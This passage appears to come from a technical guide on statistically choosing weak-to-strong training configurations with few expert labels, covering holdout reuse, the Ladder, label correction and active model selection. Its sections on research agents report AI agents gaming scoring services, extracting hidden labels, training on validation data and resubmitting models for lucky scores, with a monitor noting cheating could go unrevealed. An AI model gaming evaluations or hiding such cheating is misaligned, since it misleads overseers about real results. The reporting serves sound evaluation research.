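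Keeping a default configuration regardless of the scores avoids the winner's curse completely, and every trusted label can then go toward measuring that configuration's accuracy. But if the default is only average among the 20 students, keeping it gives up the 2.5 points that choosing with 100 labels would gain. The plain loss would have been a poor default in the experiments where the confidence term roughly tripled PGR. Favoring a default is justified only if it has already done well on similar tasks with similarly faulty labels.

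## Using the same labels for many rounds of tuning

Most of the calculations so far assume that the chooser lists every configuration before seeing any scores. In practice, people tune in rounds. For example, they score a few students, notice that a stricter label filter seemed to help, train more students with an even stricter filter, and score those on the same labels. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores far more than picking the best from a fixed list, because luck in one round affects what the chooser tries in the next.

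### How luck builds up over several rounds

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows how well they match hidden labels. Suppose an entrant with no model submits random yes-or-no answers to 300 questions, 100 times. The best of the 100 scores will be about 57%, 7 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

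But the entrant can also keep every submission that scored at least 50% and answer each question by majority vote among them. The kept submissions average about 52% on these questions, and voting combines their small advantages into a score of about 62%. With 1,000 submissions, the best single submission scores about 59%, while the vote scores about 84%. On new questions, the single submissions and the vote would all be right half the time.

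Ordinary tuning of a student can overfit the selection set, much as random guessing can. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features that were pure noise. The analyst picked the features most correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 features, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, though its true accuracy was 50%. Someone who tests many label filters on the selection set and then combines the ones that seemed to help does much the same thing.

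Adaptive reuse is worse because it greatly increases the number of students the chooser might end up scoring. A fixed list of 20 contains 20 students. If the chooser designs each student after learning only whether the last one was a new best, the number of possible students doubles almost every round and reaches about half a million over 20 rounds. If the chooser sees exact scores on 300 labels, each score has 301 possible values, and the number of possible students has 48 digits. The chooser trains only 20 of them, but which 20 depends on the labels, so a guarantee has to cover every possible student.

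### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing held-out labels safely. It uses two labeled sets. The analyst can use the first freely but can access the second only through the algorithm. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the score on the first set, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the score on the second set with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more scores.

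The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person's record. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who learns very little about any single labeled example is unlikely to produce a model that fits the whole set by luck. For m submissions, a tolerance of τ, an acceptable risk of β and a budget of B, the number of held-out labels needed is at most proportional to:

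B × ln(m/β)/τ²

Without B, this is the usual requirement for a fixed list. The number of submissions can therefore be very large, as long as few of them score much higher on the first set than they should. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true 50%.

The guarantee is useless with only a few hundred labels. With 20 submissions, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% risk and a budget of one, the noise level in the proof is so low that the privacy argument needs more than half a million labels. This follows from a formula in the longer technical paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Dwork and colleagues say their proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiments.

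In weak-to-strong training, the weak labels can't serve as the first set. A student's agreement with them normally differs from its accuracy by much more than 4 points, so nearly every submission would use up budget. The chooser would have to split the trusted labels instead. With 300 in each half and a student that is 75% accurate, the two scores would differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time by chance.

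Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) observed in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that worst-case guarantees of this kind often do no better than sample splitting, or using fresh labels for each round. They developed a method that calculates a margin of error for the particular analysis instead of the worst case, and found it could give far tighter guarantees.

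### One round of the Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler and needs only one labeled set. It records the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the last score it reported.

Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. Suppose the best student so far is right on 225 of 300 trusted labels, or 75%, and a new student is right on 231, or 77%. Exactly one of the two is right on 30 of the labels, the new student on 18 and the old student on 12. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/300), or 1.8 points. The new student leads by 2 points, which is more than the step, so the Ladder returns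 77% and records the new student as the best.

If those 30 labels had split 17 to 13, the new student would have scored 76.3%, and the Ladder would have returned 75% again. The chooser would also have seen 75% if the student had scored 60%.

This makes it hard to build on small, lucky gains. Only about five of 100 random submissions set a new best score, even without a required margin, so the entrant who votes among successful submissions has about 5 to combine instead of 52. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of this attack with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became badly inflated. The Ladder's error was no larger than would be expected from picking the best of the same number of random submissions.

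Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, but little overfitting had occurred in that competition. They suggest that reusing labels often does little harm because someone who only checks whether each new model scores well above the previous best is, in effect, already following the Ladder.

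### What the Ladder guarantees with a few hundred labels

For the version with a fixed step, Blum and Hardt prove that the announced score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, however the entrant uses the feedback. With n labels and k submissions, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Halving this bound takes roughly eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a fixed list. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to about 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness, which reduces the factor of eight to just under six.

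With 300 labels, 20 rounds and a 5% risk of failure, the best step size guarantees an error of at most 46 points. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take about 240,000 labels. The guarantee is better suited to a competition with many submissions, since going from 20 rounds to 1,000 only raises the bound to 54 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, get a much better guarantee from a stricter version. Their scoring program answers only "new best" or "not a new best" and stops after a set number of new bests. If the feedback allows N possible students, then with probability 1 − δ all their scores are within this margin of their true accuracies:

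margin = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

The table applies this formula to 20 students with a 5% risk. The margins are in percentage points.

| What the chooser learns | Possible students | 300 labels | 600 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 students are trained | 20 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| "New best" or not, stopping at the third | 191 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| "New best" or not, with no limit | about 520,000 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
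| Exact score after each student | 10⁴⁷ or more | 43 | 32 | 13 |

The second row counts the first student as the first new best, and its margin covers only the students that set a new best. These are worst-case margins, so they are a poor guide to how far off an honest tuner's scores will be. But they show how much the type of feedback matters. With 300 labels, a tuner who is told only about new bests and stops at the third gets a margin less than 2 points wider than with a fixed list, while seeing every exact score makes the guarantee useless.

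### Thirty-six thousand models tuned on the test set

Actual tuning often does much less damage than these limits allow. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, one of the largest on this question, choosing configurations on the test labels inflated accuracy by at most 2.8 points. In each of 30 runs per architecture, they drew new training, validation and test sets from one pool of data, trained 30 random configurations, and then chose a winner twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. In this paired design, both winners came from the same 30 trained models, so any difference in their test accuracy was due only to which labels were used to choose them.

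The table shows the inflation in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 models classify images, and the MNIST-1D models classify image-like signals. In the other three benchmarks, models predict whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Benchmark | Examples in the pool | Average inflation | Range across architectures |
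|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

Inflation was highest with the smallest pool and lowest with the largest, though the CIFAR-10 models were also the most accurate, which reduces chance variation. In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In 48% of CIFAR-10 runs, choosing by test labels gave a configuration just as good as choosing by validation labels, nearly always because both led to the same one.

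When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the ranking changed only by one swap between neighbors on MRPC and one on CoLA. In both cases, the difference between the two architectures was much smaller than the variation between runs.

However, they used random search, which picks every configuration without using earlier scores. The experiment therefore measures the winner's curse in a fixed list of 30 configurations, not the effect of adaptively reusing the labels. Fregonara and colleagues call random search "a weak adaptive querier" and warn that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps.

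### Research agents on large and tiny validation sets

Bertran and colleagues tested adaptive tuning by giving AI agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, language modeling and reward modeling. Each agent trained a model, received its validation score, and used the score to decide what to try next, in some cases for several hundred rounds. The agents never saw the validation examples. On all eight tasks, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on a holdout set that the agents never used.

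Bertran and colleagues suspected that good training recipes can be described in a few words, which can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set. To test this, they had another agent summarize each recipe in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without any validation scores. For 38 of 41 recipes, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's performance or did better. Without a summary, the fresh agent only matched the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

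They also repeated the search, telling the agents only whether each model was a new best. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. Some agents then trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Models rebuilt from a short summary, this time of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of those checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

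Someone tuning a student could borrow this check by describing the winning recipe in a sentence or two, then training a new student from that description with a new seed. If the gain disappears, it probably came from a lucky run or from something the description leaves out. If the gain remains, it could still be specific to the selection set, because the new student may do well on the same questions that happened to favor the recipe the first time.

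The validation sets in these experiments were large, with at least 5,000 examples in each classification task. An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate computers, shows what can happen with a tiny set. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had data from six models and could test each method by leaving one model out and predicting its score.

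Over 34 attempts, the average error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One model is too few to estimate the true error well, but the search did little more than fit the first six.

### Nine agents and an unlimited scoring service

Wen and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on adaptive reuse, because their agents were designing weak-to-strong training methods. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Seven days of hand-tuning four known methods produced a best PGR of 0.23.

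Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents shared results and code. The researchers removed all true labels from the workspaces. Agents could send their predictions to a remote service as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR on the test data. Reaching their PGR of 0.97 cost about $18,000.

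The agents used the test scores to decide what to do next, so the researchers said the test set was essentially a validation set. In the most extreme case, an agent trained a method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also found ways to learn some of the hidden labels from the scoring service. The researchers say none of them had predicted these tricks.

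Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still relied on the same tricks.

The agents had received scores on the same labels used to calculate the 0.97, so that figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain was real. Tests on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging solutions to math problems and 0.47 on judging code, twice the result of the best hand-tuned method. The second method tested reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. For these tests, the researchers could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves.

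Most of the best method's gain therefore did not come from luck with the chat labels. The second method relied heavily on the student's judgments from before any training. Those judgments were much worse on code, which probably explains why the method failed there.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using company data on which replies people found more helpful. The method estimates which labels are right by combining the weak labels with the strong model's own initial judgments. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the main experiment, but here it improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The researchers think they elicited the model's initial judgments too simply, leaving them too weak to correct the labels. The small improvement may therefore have had little to do with reusing labels. They also tried only one method.

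New labels from the same dataset might not have revealed such a problem in advance. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor altogether. This also worked on the separate, harder problems meant to test generalization. The researchers recommend using entirely new datasets to test the methods that agents discover.

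### How the follow-up held out a benchmark

In a more careful follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The experiments involved no weak supervisor, but the agents again tuned their methods by scoring them repeatedly. For each behavior, they could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, though not the test questions. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, close to the number of labels someone choosing a configuration might have.

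The researchers held out one more benchmark for each behavior and never mentioned it to the agents. It had to test the same problem as the visible ones, but with a different dataset, set of scenarios or format. For example, the visible benchmarks for hallucination included checking answers against a source text, while the hidden one used edited summaries. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden data, so the researchers did not have to rely on instructions.

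For each of the ten behaviors, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In a separate test, tuning on only one visible benchmark did not produce a method that generalized. An agent that tunes on several benchmarks at once gains less from the quirks of any one.

The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They point out that this made it a validation set for that choice, so they ran the final test with Petri, an automated tool that questions a model in simulated conversations. They acknowledge that the best visible score was biased upward because it was the highest of about 150.

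A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behavior. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents usually revealed it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal it.

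### Rules for tuning on a small selection set

The reassuring experiments had large selection sets, or chose from a list that didn't depend on earlier scores. Someone with 300 trusted labels has neither advantage if they tune one student at a time. With 5,000 labels and a discordance rate of 10%, the standard error of a lead is about 0.4 points, so a real gain of 2 points is easy to tell from noise and can guide the next design. With 300 labels, the standard error is 1.8 points, and many of the gains that guide the next round will be due to chance.

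Tuning in a few large batches is safer than tuning in many small steps. Blum and Hardt cite an algorithm whose error grows with √(r log k/n), where r is the number of rounds in which earlier scores affect later designs, k is the total number of students, and n is the number of labels. Going from two rounds to ten therefore takes about five times as many labels for the same error, while training more students in each round increases the number of labels needed much less. A chooser could score 40 varied configurations, design 40 more around the best few, and then stop.

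Between rounds, the chooser should learn as little as possible about the labels. Ideally, a colleague or a program keeps the labels and reports only whether a new student beat the current best by at least one standard error. With 300 labels and 10% discordance, this rule misses a real gain of 2 points about 46% of the time and accepts a student that is no better about 16% of the time. It is worth using only when the answer will guide further designs; for a single comparison between two finished students, taking the higher scorer is still better.

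Reading the selection questions that a student got wrong reveals much more than a score does. A filter designed to fix those mistakes will raise the score on those questions even if it doesn't help with new ones. It is better to look for error patterns in a small, separate set of trusted labels and leave the selection set unread.

A limit on submissions helps with a human tuner, but Wen and colleagues' experience suggests that it won't stop a determined agent. Several people or agents can also get around the limit by splitting the work. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels the Ladder needs for a given error grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. Everyone working on the student should therefore share one record of the best score and one submission limit. The chooser should also decide in advance how many random seeds to run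 for each configuration, compare the average scores, and not rerun a configuration because it scored badly.

None of these rules makes the winning score an unbiased estimate, so the final student still has to be tested on a checking set that was not used in tuning. If the chooser also wants to claim that the method works on other tasks, the checking set should come from a different dataset. Each checking set can be used only once, because if a disappointing result leads the chooser to change the filter, those labels have become part of the selection set and the next student has to be tested on new ones.

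## Getting more information from each expert label

Anyone who needs new labels after every disappointing check will soon run out of expert time. They will need fewer trusted labels if they combine them with the plentiful weak labels, or ask experts only the questions whose answers could change which configuration they choose. On yes-or-no questions, the second method usually saves far more expert labels.

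### Correcting the weak labels with trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, starts from a student's agreement with the cheap labels on a large set of examples. It then uses a small trusted set to measure how far that agreement is from the student's real accuracy, and adds the difference:

estimate = agreement on the large set + (accuracy − agreement on the trusted set)

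Suppose a student is 75% accurate and the cheap labels are 95% accurate. The student agrees with 7,250 of 10,000 cheap labels, or 72.5%. Experts then label another 300 questions. On these, the student matches the experts 76% of the time and the cheap labels 73% of the time. Adding this 3-point difference to 72.5% gives a corrected estimate of 75.5%. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for an estimate from the 300 expert labels alone.

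However bad the cheap labels are, the estimate is right on average, because the correction removes their bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this holds for any number of labels. Bad labels do make the estimate noisier. Let s be 1 when the student is right and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 when it agrees with the cheap label and 0 otherwise. With N cheap labels and n trusted ones:

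variance = Var(w)/N + Var(s − w)/n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is small only if marking the student's answers against the cheap labels usually gives the same result as having experts mark them.

The weak labels in the earlier 1,000-question example fail this test. The supervisor was 70% accurate, and the better student was 86% accurate but agreed with the weak labels only 76% of the time. Adding 10,000 of these weak labels to 300 trusted ones raises the estimate's standard error from 2.0 points to 3.1.

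The usual fix is to give the weak labels less weight when they are uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited weak labels, the trusted labels are worth more by this factor:

gain = 1/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between s and w. With the 95% accurate labels, ρ² is 0.76, which makes 300 trusted labels equivalent to about 1,260. The supervisor's labels give a ρ² of only 0.002, which raises the equivalent number from 300 to 301. The chooser also has to estimate the best weight from the same trusted labels, and error in that estimate could easily cancel such a small gain.

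### Why the savings stop at a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that correcting cheap labels can cut the number of trusted labels needed by at most half when the judge supplying the cheap labels is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit holds even with unlimited cheap labels.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate above. It then bounds ρ². For a given accuracy of the student and the judge, ρ² is largest either when the judge misses all of the student's mistakes or when it catches all of them. In the first case ρ² is at most 1/9, and in the second it can approach 1/2 but not exceed it.

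Even a judge that catches every mistake is of limited use. Suppose the student and the judge are both 90% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At best, the judge marks all 100 of the student's mistakes as wrong, but its own 100 errors fall on questions the student got right. The judge therefore marks 200 answers as wrong, and only half of them are. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a gain of 1.8. When the student and judge are equally accurate, the maximum gain is twice their accuracy, so it is 1.5 if both are 75% accurate.

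This limit applies to a student that has overtaken its supervisor, because the supervisor is then the less accurate judge. Such a student is also unlikely to come close to the limit. That would require the supervisor to be right wherever the student is wrong, but students learn many of their mistakes from their supervisors. In the 1,000-question example, the supervisor also made 100 of the student's 140 mistakes, so those answers counted as correct under the weak labels.

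Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. The only exceptions were when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot replies, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

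A better judge can save more expert labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the student, the limit rises to four. A judge could be this accurate if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge.

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to reduce noise. They use the trusted labels to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the model accuracy that best fits all the labels while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they separated cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few trusted labels.

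### Weak labels and the difference between two students

The factor-of-two limit applies to one student's accuracy, not to the difference in accuracy between two students. Suppose A is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, B is right on 880, and they disagree on 100. The supervisor is wrong on 150 questions, which makes it less accurate than either student, but both students get all 150 right. Its labels are therefore correct on every disagreement and give the exact difference in accuracy.

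Real supervisors will rarely be so convenient. If the students are about equally accurate, and the supervisor is right on a fraction *a* of their disagreements whichever student is right, then ρ = 2*a* − 1 for the difference in their accuracy.

| Supervisor's accuracy on the disagreements | Gain | Trusted labels needed instead of 670 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 670 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 640 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 560 |
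| 80% | 1.56 | 430 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 240 |

The 670 labels come from the paired formula for a 2-point difference at 10% discordance. Students probably disagree mostly on hard questions, where the supervisor is less accurate than usual, so the upper rows are more realistic.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies the same problem for two versions of an AI agent. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there is little difference for a judge to detect. The judge therefore helps only to the extent that its errors about the two versions are correlated.

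The best weight for measuring the difference between two students is not generally the best for measuring each student alone. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights for comparing a pair, but warn that using different weights for each pair can produce a circular ranking, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

Uncorrected weak labels can even rank the students in exactly the reverse order. On yes-or-no questions, this happens if every student is right wherever the supervisor is right and also on some questions the supervisor gets wrong.

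### Labeling only the disagreements

In the example above, about 600 of the 670 random labels go to questions where the students agree, and those labels can't change which student is ahead. Finding the disagreements takes no labels, so the chooser can send the experts a random sample of only those questions. The better student wins 60% of the disagreements, so about 65 labels are enough to rank the two correctly 95% of the time, a tenfold saving that is far larger than the weak labels are likely to offer.

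The same idea works with more students, though fewer questions can be skipped. Kuboyama compared classifiers in sets of four or eight on yes-or-no tasks from nine datasets. On average, at least two classifiers in a set disagreed on about 21% of the examples. Labeling all of those examples and no others identified the most accurate classifier in all 108 comparisons.

When questions have more than two possible answers, some of these labels won't help choose between the students because both are wrong. Questions the students disagree on are also likely to be harder for the experts, so rechecking the labels is more important.

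Labeling only the questions where two students disagree measures the difference between their accuracies, but not the accuracy of either one, because it doesn't show how often both are wrong together. If one student is right on 60% of the disagreements and the other on the remaining 40%, the first leads by 20 points on those questions, or by 2 points overall if they make up 10% of the total.

### Why a chosen sample needs weights

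When questions are picked for being difficult or disputed, a student's plain average accuracy on them is a biased estimate of its accuracy on the whole pool. Suppose a student gets 60% of the 100 disputed questions in a pool right and 90% of the 900 undisputed ones. Its true accuracy is 87%. If experts label 50 questions of each kind, the student will get about 30 of the disputed ones and 45 of the undisputed ones right, so its plain average will be about 75%.

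To correct this, the chooser divides each result by the probability that its question would be labeled. Half of the disputed questions were labeled, so each labeled one counts as two. One in 18 of the undisputed questions was labeled, so each of those counts as 18. The estimate is 30 × 2 + 45 × 18 = 870 correct answers out of 1,000, or 87%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

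The weighted estimate is unbiased but can be noisy. Its standard error here is 3.9 points, compared with 3.4 for 100 labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Kay and colleagues note that methods that choose questions one at a time and weight them this way are especially unreliable early on.

Weighting also works only if every question had some chance of being labeled. A program that always picks the most informative question gives the others no chance, so no weighting can correct the resulting average. If the chooser needs an accuracy estimate as well as a ranking, some labels should go to randomly drawn questions.

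### Dividing the pool into groups

The 50/50 sample above uses stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups and draws randomly within each. When each group gets labels in proportion to its size, the weights are equal and, if the groups are large, the estimate is never noisier than one from a simple random sample. Stratifying this way helps most when the groups differ greatly in difficulty.

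Suppose a student is 95% accurate on one half of the pool and 55% accurate on the other. A hundred labels split evenly between the halves estimate its overall accuracy as precisely as about 127 labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Neyman allocation does better by putting more labels in the half where the results vary more, here about 30 in the easy half and 70 in the hard half. Those hundred labels are as precise as about 147 random ones. But the chooser has to guess the variation in advance, and a bad guess can give a worse estimate than random sampling.

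In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues recommend predicting how likely the model is to be right on each example and grouping examples with similar predictions. The prediction can come from the model's own confidence. In their tests on an image classifier, this method saved no labels on one dataset but cut the number needed by a factor of about five or ten on others. All the examples are chosen before labeling starts, which is convenient when an outside team labels them.

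Neyman allocation also assigns every label to questions where the two students disagree when it is used to estimate the difference between them on yes-or-no questions, because that difference is always zero where they agree.

### Active model selection, one label at a time

If 20 students split ten against ten on a question, an expert's label for it gives information about every student. A label is less useful when only one student disagrees with the rest, because it mostly tests that student. Active model selection uses the labels collected so far to choose which question the expert should label next.

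*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version called Model Selector. It first gives every model the same probability of being the best. After each expert label, it multiplies each model's probability by 1 − ε if the model was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The setting ε controls how strongly one label changes the probabilities.

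For example, suppose four students each have a probability of 25% and ε is 0.4. If two of them answer a question correctly, their probabilities rise to 30% and the other two students' probabilities fall to 20%. A question that all four answer the same way leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To choose the next question, the program calculates how each possible answer would change the probabilities, then picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about which model is best. When the labels run out, it returns the model with the most correct answers on the labeled questions.

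Okanovic and colleagues found that setting ε to its natural value, the best model's error rate, overreacts to individual labels, and that larger values often work better. If that rate is 10%, a single label multiplies by nine the odds that a model that was right, rather than one that was wrong, is the best. They set ε without any expert labels by treating the models' most common answers as correct and testing which value worked best.

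Across 18 collections of models, the method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model every time. To find a model within 1 percentage point of the best, it needed up to 72% fewer, with a median reduction of about 43%. But on three of the collections, it needed 6% to 24% more labels than the best competitor. In one of these, the models' accuracy had shifted a lot since training, and random sampling was the strongest alternative.

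An earlier method, LEMR, relied more on the candidates' own answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?*, had a committee of the candidate models vote on every validation example. Experts then labeled the examples where the vote was least certain, and the program removed models from the committee if they did unusually badly before holding the next vote. At the end, it ranked all the models using the expert labels and the committee's votes on the remaining examples. In one set of experiments on classifying news articles, LEMR used 387 expert labels instead of the usual 2,000. Picking the examples at random required 1,321.

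CODA, the method by Kay and colleagues, estimates each model's behavior in more detail. For each possible true answer, it estimates how often the model gives each answer. It bases its first estimates on a comparison between the model and the consensus of all the candidates, then updates them with expert labels. CODA had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of 26 tasks.

Later work applies the same approach to language models that write text. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reports finding a near-best model with up to 85% fewer labels. In *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), questions arrive one at a time, and the program chooses whether to have each one labeled. The program found the best model with up to 72% fewer labels than the best competing method. Both figures are the best results from their studies, so the reduction on a new task is likely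 to be smaller.

### When the candidates share a mistake

A mistake that every student makes lowers their accuracy without affecting the choice between them. A method that looks only for disagreements will never find it.

A mistake that most of the students share can distort the choice between them. Suppose 14 of 20 students copy one of the supervisor's errors and six correct it. The consensus is then wrong, and the six students that learned more than their supervisor appear to be mistaken. CODA would start with lower estimates for those six and would need expert labels to raise them. LEMR would count their correct answer as wrong in the final ranking unless an expert happened to label that question.

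This kind of method can choose a model that is much less accurate than the best one available. In one set of LEMR's experiments on Yelp reviews, the model it chose without any expert labels was 14 points less accurate than the best one. The gap was still 14 points after experts had labeled 20% of the validation set, and it fell below 1 point only when they had labeled half. Hu and colleagues do not trace the cause, but votes that were wrong in the same direction would produce this pattern.

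CODA did much worse than random sampling on two tasks, with 2.3 times the total regret on one and 6.1 times on the other. On the second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, it settled on a model that gave the same answer to every question. CODA had assumed that the two answers were more evenly balanced than they were.

For weak-to-strong students, it is safer to rank the students on the expert labels alone and use the consensus only to choose which questions to label, as Model Selector does. Labeling a random sample of the disagreements is even simpler and doesn't rely on the consensus.

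### When to stop labeling

An expert can also stop labeling early if one student is clearly ahead, but the stopping rule has to account for checking the score repeatedly. If two students are equally good and the chooser runs an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points as labels come in, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19% instead of 5%.

A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. For example, experts could label randomly drawn disagreements until one student has eight more wins than the other. If the better student wins at least 60% of the disagreements, as in the 2-point example, the worse student reaches that lead first less than 4% of the time. The test takes about 37 labels on average, while a sample of fixed size would need about 75 for the same error rate.

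If the better student wins 70% of the disagreements, the experts stop after about 20 labels on average. If the students are equally good, the experts need about 64, and it doesn't matter which student wins. With 20 students, dividing a 5% risk among 19 comparisons raises the required lead from eight to 15.

Kuboyama gives a stricter rule for stopping once no answers to the remaining questions could change the winner. If A leads B by 52 to 28 and only 20 disagreements remain, B can no longer catch up. This rule is valid for any question order and never picks the wrong winner for the pool. However, it doesn't account for chance differences between that pool and new questions, and it requires labeling most of the disagreements when the students are close.

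Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results did not influence which examples the experts labeled, so combining it with active selection requires a method designed for both. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for ranking language models when earlier judgments influence which two models are compared next.

### When correcting a judge does harm

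Someone choosing a training configuration may want to correct a known bias in the weak labels before training on them. For example, language models that judge chatbot replies often prefer longer ones. The obvious remedy is to estimate how much the judge rewards length and subtract that amount from its scores.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's comparisons alone cannot reveal how much it favors longer replies regardless of quality. Suppose the judge's preference depends on each reply's quality plus c times its length. If you add δ times its length to each reply's quality and lower c by δ, the predicted verdicts are exactly the same for any δ. More verdicts therefore don't help estimate c, and in the paper's tests, 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about it.

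Correcting a judge for length assumes that longer replies are not really better. On a benchmark with deliberately misleading pairs of replies, a correction fitted using the human answers raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one group of pairs. On a benchmark of summaries, where people did tend to rate longer ones higher, a correction made without human answers lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%.

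A few trusted labels can show whether the correction helps or harms. Xu and colleagues propose using it only if the judge's corrected ranking agrees with trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. In 6,000 trials for each number of trusted comparisons, a harmful correction passed this check twice with five comparisons and never with ten or more. These trials reused only 60 sets of replies, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6% of sets.

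The check was much worse at approving helpful corrections, which it did 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% of the time with 40. A small trusted set is therefore more reliable for preventing harm than for gaining the benefit of helpful corrections.

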